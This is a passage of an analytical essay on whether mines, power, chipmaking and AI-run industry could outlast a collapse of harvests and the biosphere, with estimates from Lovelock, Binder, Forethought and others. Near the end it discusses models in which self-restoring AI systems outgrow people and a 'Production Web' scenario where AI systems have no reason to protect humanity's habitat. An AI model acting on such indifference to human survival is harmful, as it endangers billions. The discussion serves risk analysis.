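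The four reactors can generate about 3.6 gigawatts. One came back after two days, but the operator, EDF, didn't expect the last to return for a week, according to MNI's *EdF Gravelines 4 Reactor to Return on Friday Evening*. EDF said there was no danger to people or the environment.

Jellyfish returned on 10 August 2026, exactly a year after the first shutdowns. EDF turned off three reactors and halved the output of a fourth, a loss of 3.2 gigawatts. Nuclear Engineering International reported that another wave later that month shut three reactors and reduced the output of two others. Warm water helps jellyfish multiply, so they tend to arrive when hot weather has already raised demand for power and reduced the output of inland plants. Drought and heat were keeping four reactors elsewhere in France closed on 11 August.

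A partial collapse could make this worse. Many fish eat jellyfish or compete with them for plankton. After fleets overfished sardines off Namibia, jellyfish came to outweigh the fish there. A near-total collapse would eventually end the problem, because jellyfish would starve once the plankton died.

Algae cause similar trouble at desalination plants, and one bloom shut several plants in the Persian Gulf. The cells clog the filters, and the sticky substances they release coat the membranes and feed bacteria that grow there. Operators can blow tiny bubbles through the incoming water to float the algae to the surface, then skim them off. They can also draw water from deeper down, where there are fewer algae. These measures raise costs but don't depend on a healthy sea.

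### Water for chips and copper

Chip plants rinse silicon wafers in extremely pure water after most production steps. They have to purify whatever water they get, so the amount available matters more than how clean the river is.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* says that its Taiwan plants were using over 67,000 cubic metres a day of reclaimed water, which is treated waste water from outside the production line. This replaced 17% of their ordinary supply. The plants' total supply was therefore about

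67,000 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 390,000 cubic metres a day

or somewhat less if 67,000 was a peak. In 2025 the reclaimed share rose to 18%, according to TSMC's *2025 Climate and Nature Report*.

The plants also reuse water internally. A post on SemiWiki, an industry forum, relays a company speaker's claim that plants making chips on the largest wafers recover over 90% of their water. If a plant recovers a fraction *R* of the water it uses,

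new water needed = total use × (1 − R)

At 90% recovery, each litre of new water supplies ten litres of use. Raising recovery to 95% would halve the plant's need for new water, although the last few per cent are the hardest to clean. According to the same post, TSMC expects reclaimed water to replace 60% of its supply by 2030, more than three times the current share.

Part of the reclaimed water comes from city sewage, so that source would shrink if the city did. Desalination would be a safer replacement. At 3.5 kWh per cubic metre, desalinating the plants' entire supply would take about 0.5 terawatt-hours a year, or around 2% of the electricity TSMC already uses. Preparing for a drought costs little compared with the value of the chips, though a drought can stop a chip plant that hasn't prepared.

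#### Copper from the desert

Chile produces about a quarter of the world's mined copper, much of it in the Atacama Desert, where almost nothing grows. *Consumo de Agua en la Minería del Cobre* (2025), by the state copper commission Cochilco, reports that copper mines took in 7.76 cubic metres of seawater a second in 2024, 14.7% more than the year before. Seawater made up 34.1% of the new water they used. They desalinated 5.43 cubic metres a second and used the other 2.33 untreated.

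Seawater's share had been 36% in 2023, according to Cochilco's *Consumo de agua en la minería del cobre 2023*. It fell in 2024 because many mines had started to report rain that fell on their sites, whether or not they used it. Without the 2.7 cubic metres a second that this added, the share for 2024 would be about 39%. A decade earlier the mines took in 1.7 cubic metres of seawater a second.

Recycled water met 71% of the mines' water needs. The mines still lost 18.13 cubic metres of water a second, mostly to evaporation and in the wet waste left after grinding the ore. Over the year they produced 5.5 million tonnes of copper, so they lost about 104 cubic metres of water per tonne.

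Supplying all of this water from the sea would be affordable. Desalinating the 104 cubic metres used per tonne of copper and pumping it up to a mine at 3,000 metres takes at least 1,200 kWh, or perhaps 1,500 kWh after allowing for pump losses. At 10 cents per kWh, the higher figure comes to $150. Even if pipelines and desalination plants tripled the cost, it would be less than 5% of the roughly $10,000 price of a tonne of copper. Each cubic metre of water used produces nearly $100 worth of copper, compared with about 17 cents' worth of wheat.

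The Atacama mines are also good evidence that mining doesn't need a forest nearby, though the mines rely on ships and trucks to bring food for their workers.

### Does half the economy depend on nature?

Official ratings suggest a much greater dependence. In 2020 the World Economic Forum estimated that industries producing $44 trillion a year, over half of world GDP, were moderately or highly dependent on nature. In February 2026 IPBES (2026), the intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, published a report on business. Seventy-nine experts produced it over three years, according to Carbon Brief's *Four key takeaways on how nature loss threatens the global economy*. The report says that "All businesses depend on and impact biodiversity" (quoted in Down To Earth's *Businesses are destroying the very natural systems they depend on to survive*, 2026).

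The Forum's $44 trillion total counts the whole output of every industry that depends on nature to some degree, just as the claim that pollinators provide 35% of the world's food counts the whole harvest of every crop that pollinators help produce. About $31 trillion of the total comes from industries classed as moderately dependent.

Analysts often take such ratings from ENCORE, a free tool that a non-profit and two United Nations bodies maintain. For each kind of production, the ratings run from very low to very high, based on how badly the work would suffer if an ecosystem service failed and how much money the business would lose.

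For mining, power and electronics, almost all of the dependence in these ratings comes from water, climate and protection from hazards such as floods and erosion. ENCORE's original list had 21 services. Two were surface water and groundwater, and most of the rest were natural processes such as keeping rivers steady, holding soil in place and reducing floods. Only three supplied something from living things: fibres and similar materials, genetic material and the muscle power of animals. A copper mine uses very little of these, and a hydroelectric dam, which depends heavily on its river, depends hardly at all on plant materials. The main exceptions are power stations that burn wood or crops, since their fuel comes from living things.

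So the ratings mostly measure dependence on conditions that ecosystems regulate but that would not vanish along with life. Rivers carry roughly 40,000 cubic kilometres of water to the sea each year, and winds bring the same amount back to land. That exchange would continue without plants, though rain would fall in different places and more of it would run off in floods. A mine has to close or find other water if its river disappears, but the death of every tree upstream would not usually cause that.

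An industry-wide rating is also a poor guide to a particular site. A copper mine in the Atacama that pumps in seawater has a replacement for river water, while a copper mine in a rainforest may not. Better data would help, but under 1% of listed companies track their effects on nature, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *IPBES report* (2026).

Every business depends on nature, as IPBES says, if only because its workers need food. This claim is too broad to identify which businesses would survive without nature.

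### Lovelock's argument that machines need life

The British scientist James Lovelock thought machines would need living things for a more basic reason, to keep the planet cool. With the biologist Lynn Margulis, he had developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life and its surroundings together regulate the Earth and keep it habitable. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract from his book *Novacene*, he applied this to electronic beings, which he called cyborgs even though they would have no flesh. His argument runs roughly as follows:

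1. The sun is slowly getting brighter.
2. Living things help to keep the Earth cool, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. Electronic beings, like people, could not tolerate temperatures much above 50°C.
4. They would therefore want to keep the living world, people included.

Lovelock concluded that people need not fear such beings, "initially at least", but he didn't expect the arrangement to last. Powell's *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* describes the later stages of Lovelock's forecast, in which machines might cool the planet themselves, for instance with mirrors over large areas of land, and might replace plants with solar-powered devices. Lovelock wrote, "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die."

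The 50°C limit is reasonable for people and most crops but doubtful for machines. Computer chips routinely run at 80°C or more, and many car parts have to work at 125°C. Hot air makes machines harder to cool and lowers their output, but not by enough to be a reason to shut them down. A solar panel, for example, loses about 0.4% of its output for each degree of warming.

#### The brightening sun

The sun brightens by about 1% every 100 million years. The Earth absorbs an average of 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so 1% more adds about 2.4 watts. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. The sun will therefore take

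3.7 ÷ 2.4 × 100 million ≈ 150 million years

to add as much heat as one doubling of carbon dioxide. At the current rate of emissions, people could double today's level in under two centuries. Any machine that planned less than a few million years ahead could ignore the brightening.

Life does help to offset the sun's gradual brightening over such long periods. Rain and carbon dioxide slowly dissolve rock, and the carbon ends up in limestone on the seabed. Roots and microbes speed this up. If they disappeared, carbon dioxide would build up over hundreds of thousands of years until the air was hot enough for rock to dissolve as fast as before.

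#### What land and sea absorb today

Living things also absorb carbon fast enough to slow the current rise in carbon dioxide. People release about 11 billion tonnes of carbon a year by burning fossil fuels and clearing land. By recent estimates, plants and soils take up roughly 2.5 to 3 billion tonnes of it and the ocean about 3 billion. The rest stays in the air and raises the concentration of carbon dioxide by about 2.5 parts per million a year.

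Each ppm is equivalent to 2.13 billion tonnes of carbon. If plants and soils stopped absorbing carbon but didn't release any, the annual rise would increase by up to

3 ÷ 2.13 ≈ 1.4 ppm

to nearly 4 ppm. That would speed up global warming by more than half, but it would still take about a century to add 140 ppm.

The ocean would keep absorbing carbon even if everything in it died, because most of its present uptake is carbon dioxide dissolving in seawater, which happens when the air holds more of it than the surface water does. When plankton die, some of their carbon sinks into the deep ocean, which keeps carbon dioxide lower in the surface water and therefore in the air. Without plankton, that deep carbon would return over several centuries and could raise atmospheric carbon dioxide by roughly 150 to 200 ppm.

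#### What dead forests and soils would release

The bigger danger is the carbon already stored in living things and soils. Using the totals given earlier for oxygen, and assuming that all of it decayed and none dissolved in the sea, the increase would be

(550 + 2,400) ÷ 2.13 ≈ 1,400 ppm

on top of today's level of about 430 ppm. With the lower estimate of soil carbon, 1,500 billion tonnes, the increase would be about 960 ppm.

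The true peak would be lower. Leaves rot within a year or two, but tree trunks take decades, and some soil carbon lasts for centuries or longer. The ocean would also absorb much of the carbon released. Fires would speed up the release, since a dead forest burns easily.

The table uses a standard rule of thumb:

warming = 3°C × log₂(new level ÷ 430)

The 3°C figure is a central estimate of the warming from each doubling of carbon dioxide, but the true value could plausibly be 2.5°C or 4°C. The third case assumes that half the carbon escapes within a century and that the ocean absorbs 40% of what escapes.

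| Case | Carbon dioxide | Eventual warming from this cause |
|---|---|---|
| All living matter and the higher soil estimate, no ocean uptake | About 1,800 ppm | 6.2°C |
| All living matter and the lower soil estimate, no ocean uptake | About 1,400 ppm | 5.1°C |
| Half the carbon in a century, with ocean uptake | About 850 ppm | 2.9°C |

Bare ground would offset some of this warming, because it is usually paler than forest and reflects more sunlight. But land without plants gets hotter during the day, because it has no leaves to cool it by releasing water.

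Lovelock was therefore right that killing the living world would heat the planet, and the warming would come far sooner than his argument about the sun suggests. Three to six degrees of warming would be terrible for any people left, and over the following centuries it would raise the sea by many metres and flood ports and coastal factories. But most of the Earth would stay far below 50°C, and machines could move inland.

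Powell also writes that oxygen would plummet if green plants disappeared. As shown earlier, that would take hundreds of thousands of years.

### Cooling the planet with machines

Lovelock expected engineers, human or electronic, to be able to cool the planet directly. The cheapest known method is to spray sulphur dioxide into the upper air, where it forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines released 15 to 20 million tonnes of the gas and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two. Common estimates put the cost of spraying it from aircraft at $10 billion to $20 billion a year per degree of cooling.

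At that price, offsetting the 2.9°C in the third case would cost $29 billion to $58 billion a year, which is tiny by the standards of world industry. Offsetting 6°C would mean cancelling the effect of about 3% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would be harder, because the droplets merge into bigger ones that reflect less light and fall out sooner.

Mirrors on the ground would be a poor choice. A mirror in a bright desert might send an extra 115 watts per square metre back into space, averaged over day and night. The third case adds about 3.6 watts over every square metre of the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so the mirrors would have to cover

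3.6 × 510 million ÷ 115 ≈ 16 million square kilometres

which is nearly the area of Russia. That is roughly half of all the world's desert, and the mirrors would need cleaning.

A robotic industrial base could therefore probably do without the cooling that living things provide. It would need high-altitude aircraft and sulphur, both of which existing industry could produce. Most of the carbon would take decades or longer to escape, so there would be time to build the aircraft.

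The main weakness of this method is that someone has to keep it going. The droplets fall out within a year or two, while part of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for thousands of years. If the flights stopped, most of the warming they had been preventing would arrive within a decade or two. A self-repairing industry might keep the flights going for centuries without a long break, but one that still depended on human crews might not, especially if the crews were short of food.

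## Human workers as industry's main link to the biosphere

The people who run today's mines, power stations and chip plants have to eat, as would any crews who sprayed sulphur into the upper air. Their need for food makes industry depend on living things much more than its use of rubber, rosin or wood chips does.

Chipmaking is a good example because it uses so little plant material. By common estimates, about two million people work in it worldwide. An adult who eats 2,100 kcal a day needs the equivalent of

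2,100 × 365 ÷ 3,400 ≈ 225 kilograms of grain a year

so chip workers eat about 450,000 tonnes between them. That is 75 to 150 times the weight of the carbon from living trees that goes into making chip-grade silicon. The food is also much harder to replace than the wood, because people have to build and run the tanks that could grow an alternative.

### How many people industry has to feed

Mining and quarrying companies employ about 21 million people, not counting the tens of millions who dig in small informal mines. Power stations and grids employ roughly 20 million. Including the chip workers, the total is 43 million, just over 1% of the world's workforce.

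These industries would soon stop without truck drivers, machine builders, chemical workers and many others. All of industry, including manufacturing and construction, employs roughly 850 million people. The table shows how long the world's 850 million tonnes of stored grain would last if only certain groups ate it. To include families, it assumes 2.2 people per worker, the worldwide ratio.

| Who eats | People | Grain a year | How long the stock lasts |
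|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in mining, power and chipmaking | 43 million | 10 million tonnes | Over 80 years, if it did not spoil |
| All workers in industry | 850 million | 190 million tonnes | 4.4 years |
| All workers in industry and their families | 1.9 billion | 420 million tonnes | 2 years |
| Everyone | 8 billion | 1,800 million tonnes | 170 days |

There is physically enough grain to keep industry staffed for two years after a total crop failure. But six billion people would get none of it, and it is hard to see how governments could guard the grain, or why workers would keep turning up while their neighbours starved.

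Governments have sometimes given workers larger rations than other people when food was short. During the siege of Leningrad in late 1941, officials gave manual workers 250 grams of bread a day and most other people 125. Most of the city's factories still stopped that winter, largely because electricity and fuel ran out.

Underfed workers also become less useful long before they die. In 1944 and 1945, researchers in Minnesota fed 36 healthy men about 1,570 kcal a day for 24 weeks. The men lost roughly a quarter of their weight, and their strength and stamina fell sharply, so a miner on that diet would soon be unable to do his job.

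### How much robots do in late 2026

Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics, the robot industry's trade body. At that rate, the number would double every eight years.

South Korea has the most robots relative to its workforce, with 1,220 for every 10,000 employees, or about one for every eight. Germany has 449, or about one for every 22, according to the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe Asia and Americas*. Most industrial robots are stationary arms that weld, lift or place parts, while people bring supplies, fix breakdowns and do the fiddly assembly.

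Humanoid robots might take over more of that work, but they are still rare. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. IFR counts only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. DCNews' Romanian report on the IFR figures, *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, adds that many buyers wanted them to generate training data for AI models, and that carmakers testing them usually have fewer than ten.

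Some workplaces already need few people on site. Mining companies run a few thousand driverless trucks, though technicians still have to change the tyres. Rio Tinto supervises its Australian iron mines from a control room about 1,500 kilometres away. A solar farm can run for weeks without a visit, whereas a nuclear plant typically employs 500 or more people for each reactor. In chip plants, overhead carriers move wafers between machines, but TSMC still employs over 80,000 people.

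### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a physicist who studies AI and biological risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how fast industry could grow if robots could do all of this work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he assumes AI that can do any work people can do at a competitive cost, but no other new technology, and concludes that physical output could double about every year.

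The calculation relies on an input-output table, a record of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict US steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. The most recent detailed US table describes 402 industries in 2017.

Binder explains the method in *AI industrial takeoff part 1*, which keeps 398 of these industries and adds two more, for robots and computing. It works like this:

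1. For each industry, find out how much of every good it uses up to make a dollar's worth of output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment it needs, and how quickly they wear out.
3. Replace its workers with robots and computing power.
4. Find the mix of industries that can grow fastest if nobody consumes anything and every industry grows at the same rate.

In symbols, the last step looks for the largest growth rate *g* that satisfies

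x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is what the industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *Bx* is the stock of equipment they need. The output left after *Ax* and *Dx* becomes new equipment, which equals *g* times the existing stock.

#### An economy with two industries

A hypothetical economy makes only materials and machines. Making $1 of machines uses up 50 cents of materials. For every $1 of annual output, each industry needs $1 of machines in place, plus 5 cents' worth of robots and computers to do the work. A tenth of the equipment wears out each year.

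The 5 cents is roughly what Binder's estimates imply. Wages might be 30 cents of each dollar of output, and he estimates that the equipment to replace a dollar of yearly wages costs about 15 cents.

If the machine industry makes *x* a year, including the robots, the materials industry has to make 0.5*x*. Together they need

1.05 × (x + 0.5x) = 1.575x

of equipment. New machines add *x* to this stock each year, or 63% of it. After replacing the 10% that wears out, the stock grows at a rate of 0.53 a year, so

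doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 1.3 years

If robots and computers cost ten times as much, the doubling time only rises to 2.0 years, because most of the equipment is ordinary machinery. Binder likewise finds that a tenfold cost increase gives a doubling time of just over two years for factories that keep today's hours.

With human workers, the growth would soon stop. Once every worker had a machine, extra machines would stand idle.

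#### What the full table gives

Binder's results depend on how intensively factories run, how long buildings take to put up, and how much people consume. The second, third and fourth rows below assume that equipment takes a month to come into use and buildings take six, and that mining needs twice as much equipment as it does today. "Emergency" hours are the hours factory operators say they could run their plants in a national emergency.

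| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency hours, no delays | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Emergency hours, with delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Factories running every hour of the week | 0.95 | 9 months |
| Emergency hours, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

These rates are so high mainly because Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. The robots would also pay for themselves quickly. One that costs $30,000 and replaces $30 an hour of labour around the clock does so in six weeks:

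30,000 ÷ (30 × 24 × 7) ≈ 6

Tables for 18 other rich countries give broadly similar results, so the finding doesn't seem to be specific to the United States. Binder could not find reliable data for China, which has by far the most factory robots.

The method is good for showing that equipment could reproduce quickly, but much less useful for judging whether anyone will make the robots it assumes. A user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood".

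### What industry would still buy from farms and forests

If we added a farm to the two-industry economy, it would have no customers, since neither industry buys food. The same happens in the real table. A steelworks pays wages, its workers buy bread, and statisticians record the bread as household consumption, so when Binder sets consumption to zero, nearly all of farming disappears from the calculation.

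A few meals appear as business costs instead. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a later post in Binder's series, gives the example of a mining company that buys lunch for its workers. When the post excludes such purchases, along with offices, payroll systems and truck cabs, the growth rate rises from about 0.68 to 0.88 a year. By that estimate, accommodating people reduces a fast-growing industry's growth rate by almost a quarter, mostly because of office buildings.

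However, purchases from farms and forests do not fall to zero, because the basic calculation holds every industry to its 2017 methods. Builders still buy timber, warehouses still buy pallets and paper mills still buy wood. Some maize purchases probably remain too, because trucks need fuel and American refiners blend petrol with ethanol made from maize. Industries make these purchases because of price, habit or law, and all have substitutes made from minerals or fossil stocks.

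Part 3 still allows 60 days for growing and delivering farm products and 90 days for timber, on the basis that loggers cut trees that are already standing. Assuming a one-year biological cycle instead would shift its fastest growth rates, which run from about 1.1 to 1.8 a year, by 0.15 to 0.45. That is a large effect for such small industries. When output doubles every few months, waiting a year for any input slows growth a lot.

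Real trees take decades, and an economy that doubled every year could not keep using wood as it does now. Suppose that its timber use started at today's billion tonnes a year and grew with everything else. After ten years it would be

2¹⁰ × 1 billion ≈ 1,000 billion tonnes a year

which is about the dry weight of everything now alive. A robotic industry that grew this fast would have to stop using most wood within a few years, whether or not the forests were healthy. So Binder's table overstates how much such an industry would depend on forests.

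The table understates industry's dependence on water and climate because it records only what businesses pay for, and power stations don't pay for rain. The private figures also left out roads, public water systems and publicly owned power companies, which Binder had to add separately. He names oil as the one resource that would truly run short, and estimates that switching to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

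### How soon robots could replace workers

Binder's figure of yearly doubling applies to an industry that is already automated. He estimates that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years.

During those years the new industry would still depend on people. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models investors who divert part of the ordinary economy's output to build an autonomous sector, which then reinvests everything it makes. If its equipment is worth *K*, and investors put in a fraction *s* of a constant yearly GDP, *Y*, then

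growth of K = gK + sY

K after t years = (sY/g) × (eᵍᵗ − 1)

With *s* at 1% and *g* at 0.59, the autonomous sector's equipment would be worth about 31% of a year's GDP after five years. US industry used about $34 trillion of equipment and infrastructure in 2017, or 1.7 times GDP, so the new sector would be less than a fifth as large. If harvests failed in the fifth year, the sector would lose its outside suppliers. It would survive only if it could already make everything it needed, which is an assumption built into the equation.

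#### A tenfold gain that still needs people

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI:

1. **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise them and plan whole factories. Workers become about twice as productive, better organisation triples output, and office workers who move to manual jobs double it again. The product is 12, which the note rounds to about 10.
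2. **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots do the manual work and make more robots. Their number doubles in about a year at first.
3. **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines build things and copy themselves, perhaps in days or weeks.

Their estimate for the second stage starts from US manufacturing, which produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment. (The note prints billions, evidently a slip.) If all of that value became new equipment, the stock would double in

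5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2 years

Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less. The starting figure is generous, because much of what factories produce is food, clothes and medicine, and not all the equipment that makes those can switch to making machine tools.

In the first stage, industry would produce ten times as much with about twice as many manual workers, all of whom would need food. An agricultural collapse at this point would stop far more production than one today. Output can therefore rise a long way before industry's need for food falls at all.

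The third stage is much more speculative. Forethought bases its speed limit on animal populations, which can double in days for fruit flies and in about six weeks for rats, but these animals don't build factories.

#### Gears and factory floors

Denain and Rivière assume that useful robots arrive and demand becomes enormous, but that ordinary engineers and factory workers still make the robots. They then look at earlier production booms, factory construction and the supply of parts.

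In earlier booms, such as US fighter production in the Second World War, yearly growth rose by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2. A similar increase would give robot arms, drones and other established types a doubling time of 10 to 16 months.

A new robot factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if funding is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would take about 10 square kilometres of factory floor, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff.

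The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers took the world's entire supply, they could make about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to expand enough to supply 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They think 5 to 10 million is plausible.

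Binder assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. At that rate, 10 million robots could do the work of 40 million people, nearly as many as mining, power and chipmaking employ. That is an upper limit, because today's humanoids can't do most of those jobs.

| | Binder | Forethought | Denain and Rivière |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the manual work | Robots | People directed by AI, then robots | People |
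| Evidence | What US industries bought in 2017 | Value of factory output compared with equipment, and robot costs | Past booms, building times, supply of parts |
| Main result | Output doubles about yearly | A tenfold gain, then robots double in about a year | Perhaps 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 |
| Food for workers | None once automation is complete | Needed throughout the first stage | Needed throughout |

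These estimates don't really conflict, because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots, which is the process Binder and Forethought try to measure. Robot makers expect something very different from either estimate. IFR forecasts 655,000 industrial robot installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel global*. That is growth of about 7% a year.

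### The last jobs

Some jobs may resist automation for a long time, but Binder makes a good case that this need not stall growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people whose jobs had been automated could do the remaining tasks.

It doesn't make industry independent of people. If one task in 20 needs a human, then

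output = min(machines, workers ÷ 0.05)

and output is still zero when there are no workers.

Partial automation reduces the number of people who must be fed to keep industry running. If one-twentieth of today's 850 million industrial workers could maintain current output, about 42 million workers would need food, or 94 million people including their families. They would eat 21 million tonnes of grain a year, about 2.5% of the world's stocks. Roughly 200 large factories making food from gas could feed them after that. Almost any large government could manage this if it prepared, so a mostly automated industry would have a good chance of outlasting a famine that killed billions.

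#### Repairs and spare parts

The essay *Toward deep automation* argues that humanoids are a poor way to run a factory. If a product takes 1,000 movements to make, a line of 1,000 simple devices, each making one movement, could produce it far more cheaply than 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much per dollar.

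The hard part is building the production line, which means assembling unusual parts that nobody has put together before. The essay calls such tasks among the most challenging to automate but also the least important, because they are infrequent. That is right for everyday costs, but infrequent tasks matter a great deal if industry has to survive without people. A bearing that fails once in five years can still stop a furnace until someone or something finds the fault, makes the part and fits it.

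Without repairs, a robot workforce would shrink steadily. If a tenth of the robots failed for good each year, the share left after ten years would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

and production would probably stop much sooner, when the first essential machine had no replacement.

Engineers who study self-copying machines use the term "vitamins" for the parts a system can't make for itself. A 1980 NASA study estimated that a factory on the Moon could make 90% to 96% of its own parts and would import the rest, mainly electronics. The factory would still depend on those imports, because its robots couldn't work without control chips.

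Chips are the most worrying example on Earth as well. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it relies on specialised suppliers. A commenter on Part 1 thought that chip production would be the main obstacle to yearly doubling. Binder answered that chip plants are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, though he accepted that a bottleneck might be hidden within a larger sector of the table. The commenter's argument is stronger when it comes to survival, because a table of 398 industries can show that there is enough money and steel for chip plants, but not whether anyone other than ASML's engineers knows how to align the mirrors in its machines.

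#### Nobody has built one

No group of machines has ever mined its own ore, made its own chips and copied itself without people. One of the nearest examples is at FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build other robots and can reportedly run unattended for up to 30 days, but people supply the parts. Another is the RepRap 3D printer, which can print many of its own plastic pieces, but someone has to buy the motors and electronics and assemble it.

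Binder accepts that the factories for an automated economy do not yet exist. His main argument against sceptics is that nothing in the production data rules out rapid growth once machines can do the work. This seems right but incomplete, because the data come from an economy in which people noticed the faults that the recipes leave out, such as a leaking valve or a mislabelled drum. The amount of this unrecorded work will become clear only when someone tries to run a whole supply chain without it.

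### When AI systems need people to restore them

If AI systems depend on people for repairs, a collapse that killed those people would threaten the systems too. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, draft, November 2026) studies this dependence with a mathematical model of two populations, one human and one AI.

AI systems in the model copy themselves, and those of the same type share software and equipment. Shocks occasionally hit many of them at once. Afterwards, people may restore them, or they may have some ability to restore themselves. Each system spends part of its effort helping people, which makes the human population grow, and the rest on its own growth, which harms the population. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people.

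In the first case, AI systems can't restore themselves at all, and people's ability to restore them disappears as the human population shrinks. Lo and Zhao prove that the number of people does not fall towards zero. As their number falls, each shock destroys more of the AI population, so AI does less harm to people and they can recover.

If human help stops completely, the next shock wipes out the AI systems. Let *p* be the chance of a shock in each AI generation, and *M* the number of AI generations in one human generation. The chance that the systems die out within a human generation is at least

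1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With a 2% chance of a shock and 50 AI generations, that is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The result changes if AI systems can restore themselves well enough to grow without people, and to outgrow them. AI then expands without limit, and people survive only if the systems keep devoting enough of their effort to helping them. In one set of simulations, the required share of effort was 32%. AI systems reached that share within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs with the same starting point and different random shocks. In the two runs that Lo and Zhao show in detail, people flourished after five early shocks but declined towards zero after only one, because with fewer shocks the AI population grew before people could build up their capacity to restore AI systems.

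The proof gives people less safety than it might seem to. A population that doesn't fall towards zero could still lose most of its members, and a real population can die out after falling below some small number. The protection also depends on AI systems being entirely unable to restore themselves. And the model has no farms. If harvests failed for some other reason, AI systems that needed people would fail along with those people, whatever the systems had done to help.

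Self-restoration in the model closely matches the spare-parts problem in real industry. An AI system that can patch its own software but can't replace a burnt-out transformer still needs electricians, who need food from crops or factories.

### One week, one year and ten years after the harvests fail

Suppose most crops and pasture fail worldwide, but mines, power stations and factories suffer no direct damage. The table shows what fails first at each point for three kinds of industry. "Mostly automated" means people still do one task in 20.

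| Time | Industry run by people | Industry mostly automated | Robotic industrial base |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | Food in the shops, as people hoard and countries ban exports. Factories keep running. | Food in the shops. Production hardly changes. | Nothing. |
| One year | Attendance at work, wherever grain has run out. Fuel deliveries and power cuts follow. | Specialist repairs, unless owners have stored food for technicians and their families. | Small supplies made from crops, such as starch and some solvents, until substitutes arrive. |
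| Ten years | Advanced chips, which need the most suppliers. Survivors may keep simpler industries going around their food factories. | Chips and precision parts, if too few trained people are left to make them. | Any part the base can't make for itself, once the stock runs out. |

In the first week, frightened shoppers would empty the shops long before the world ran short of food, because shops in most cities hold only a few days' supply. Most people would still go to work, partly because they would need the money. Companies that sell to households might close sooner, since people would stop buying things like furniture during a famine, but copper mines would barely be affected.

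Countries would differ greatly by the end of the first year. Those that import most of their grain could run out within weeks, while the United States might still have months of food left, depending on the season when the crops failed. Industry would stop sooner in some countries than in others. But even countries with plenty of food would lose suppliers, since a mine in one of them may need a pump made in a country that is short of food.

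Electricity would probably fail next in the hungry countries. Coal-fired power stations usually hold a few weeks' fuel, and gas-fired ones rely on pipelines that need constant attention. When the power fails, water pumps, telephones and refrigerators fail too, which makes it even harder for people to keep working. In the mostly automated case, a small fraction of the workforce could keep the power on, provided their food was already in a guarded warehouse.

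By the tenth year, most of the grain stored before the collapse would be gone or spoiled. Any industry that still employed people would depend on farms that had recovered or on food factories built since. Skilled workers would also be scarce. Training an engineer to run a chip plant takes years, so a group that had lost most of its engineers in the first year could not quickly replace them, even with plenty of food.

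Rubber would be a less obvious problem for a robotic base. Rubber trees might survive an agricultural collapse, but people now tap them by hand, so robots would have to learn to tap them or make synthetic rubber instead. If robots could do all human work, as the definition assumes, they could do either.

How a crop failure affected a robotic base would also depend on what caused the failure. A disease that killed only crops would leave the base untouched, but soot or volcanic haze thick enough to ruin harvests would also dim the light on its solar panels. If the base ran mainly on sunlight, its electricity would fail within days, long before it ran short of anything that farms produce, though a base that ran on uranium or gas would keep running.

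## Whether AI systems would protect a habitat they do not need

If AI systems ran an industry that could continue after harvests failed, they would have little practical reason to prevent the failure. People could die even if none of the systems meant to kill them.

### The Production Web

Critch's contrast between people and machines is the last step of a story he calls the Production Web, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The main version goes roughly like this:

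1. Software learns to do managers' jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
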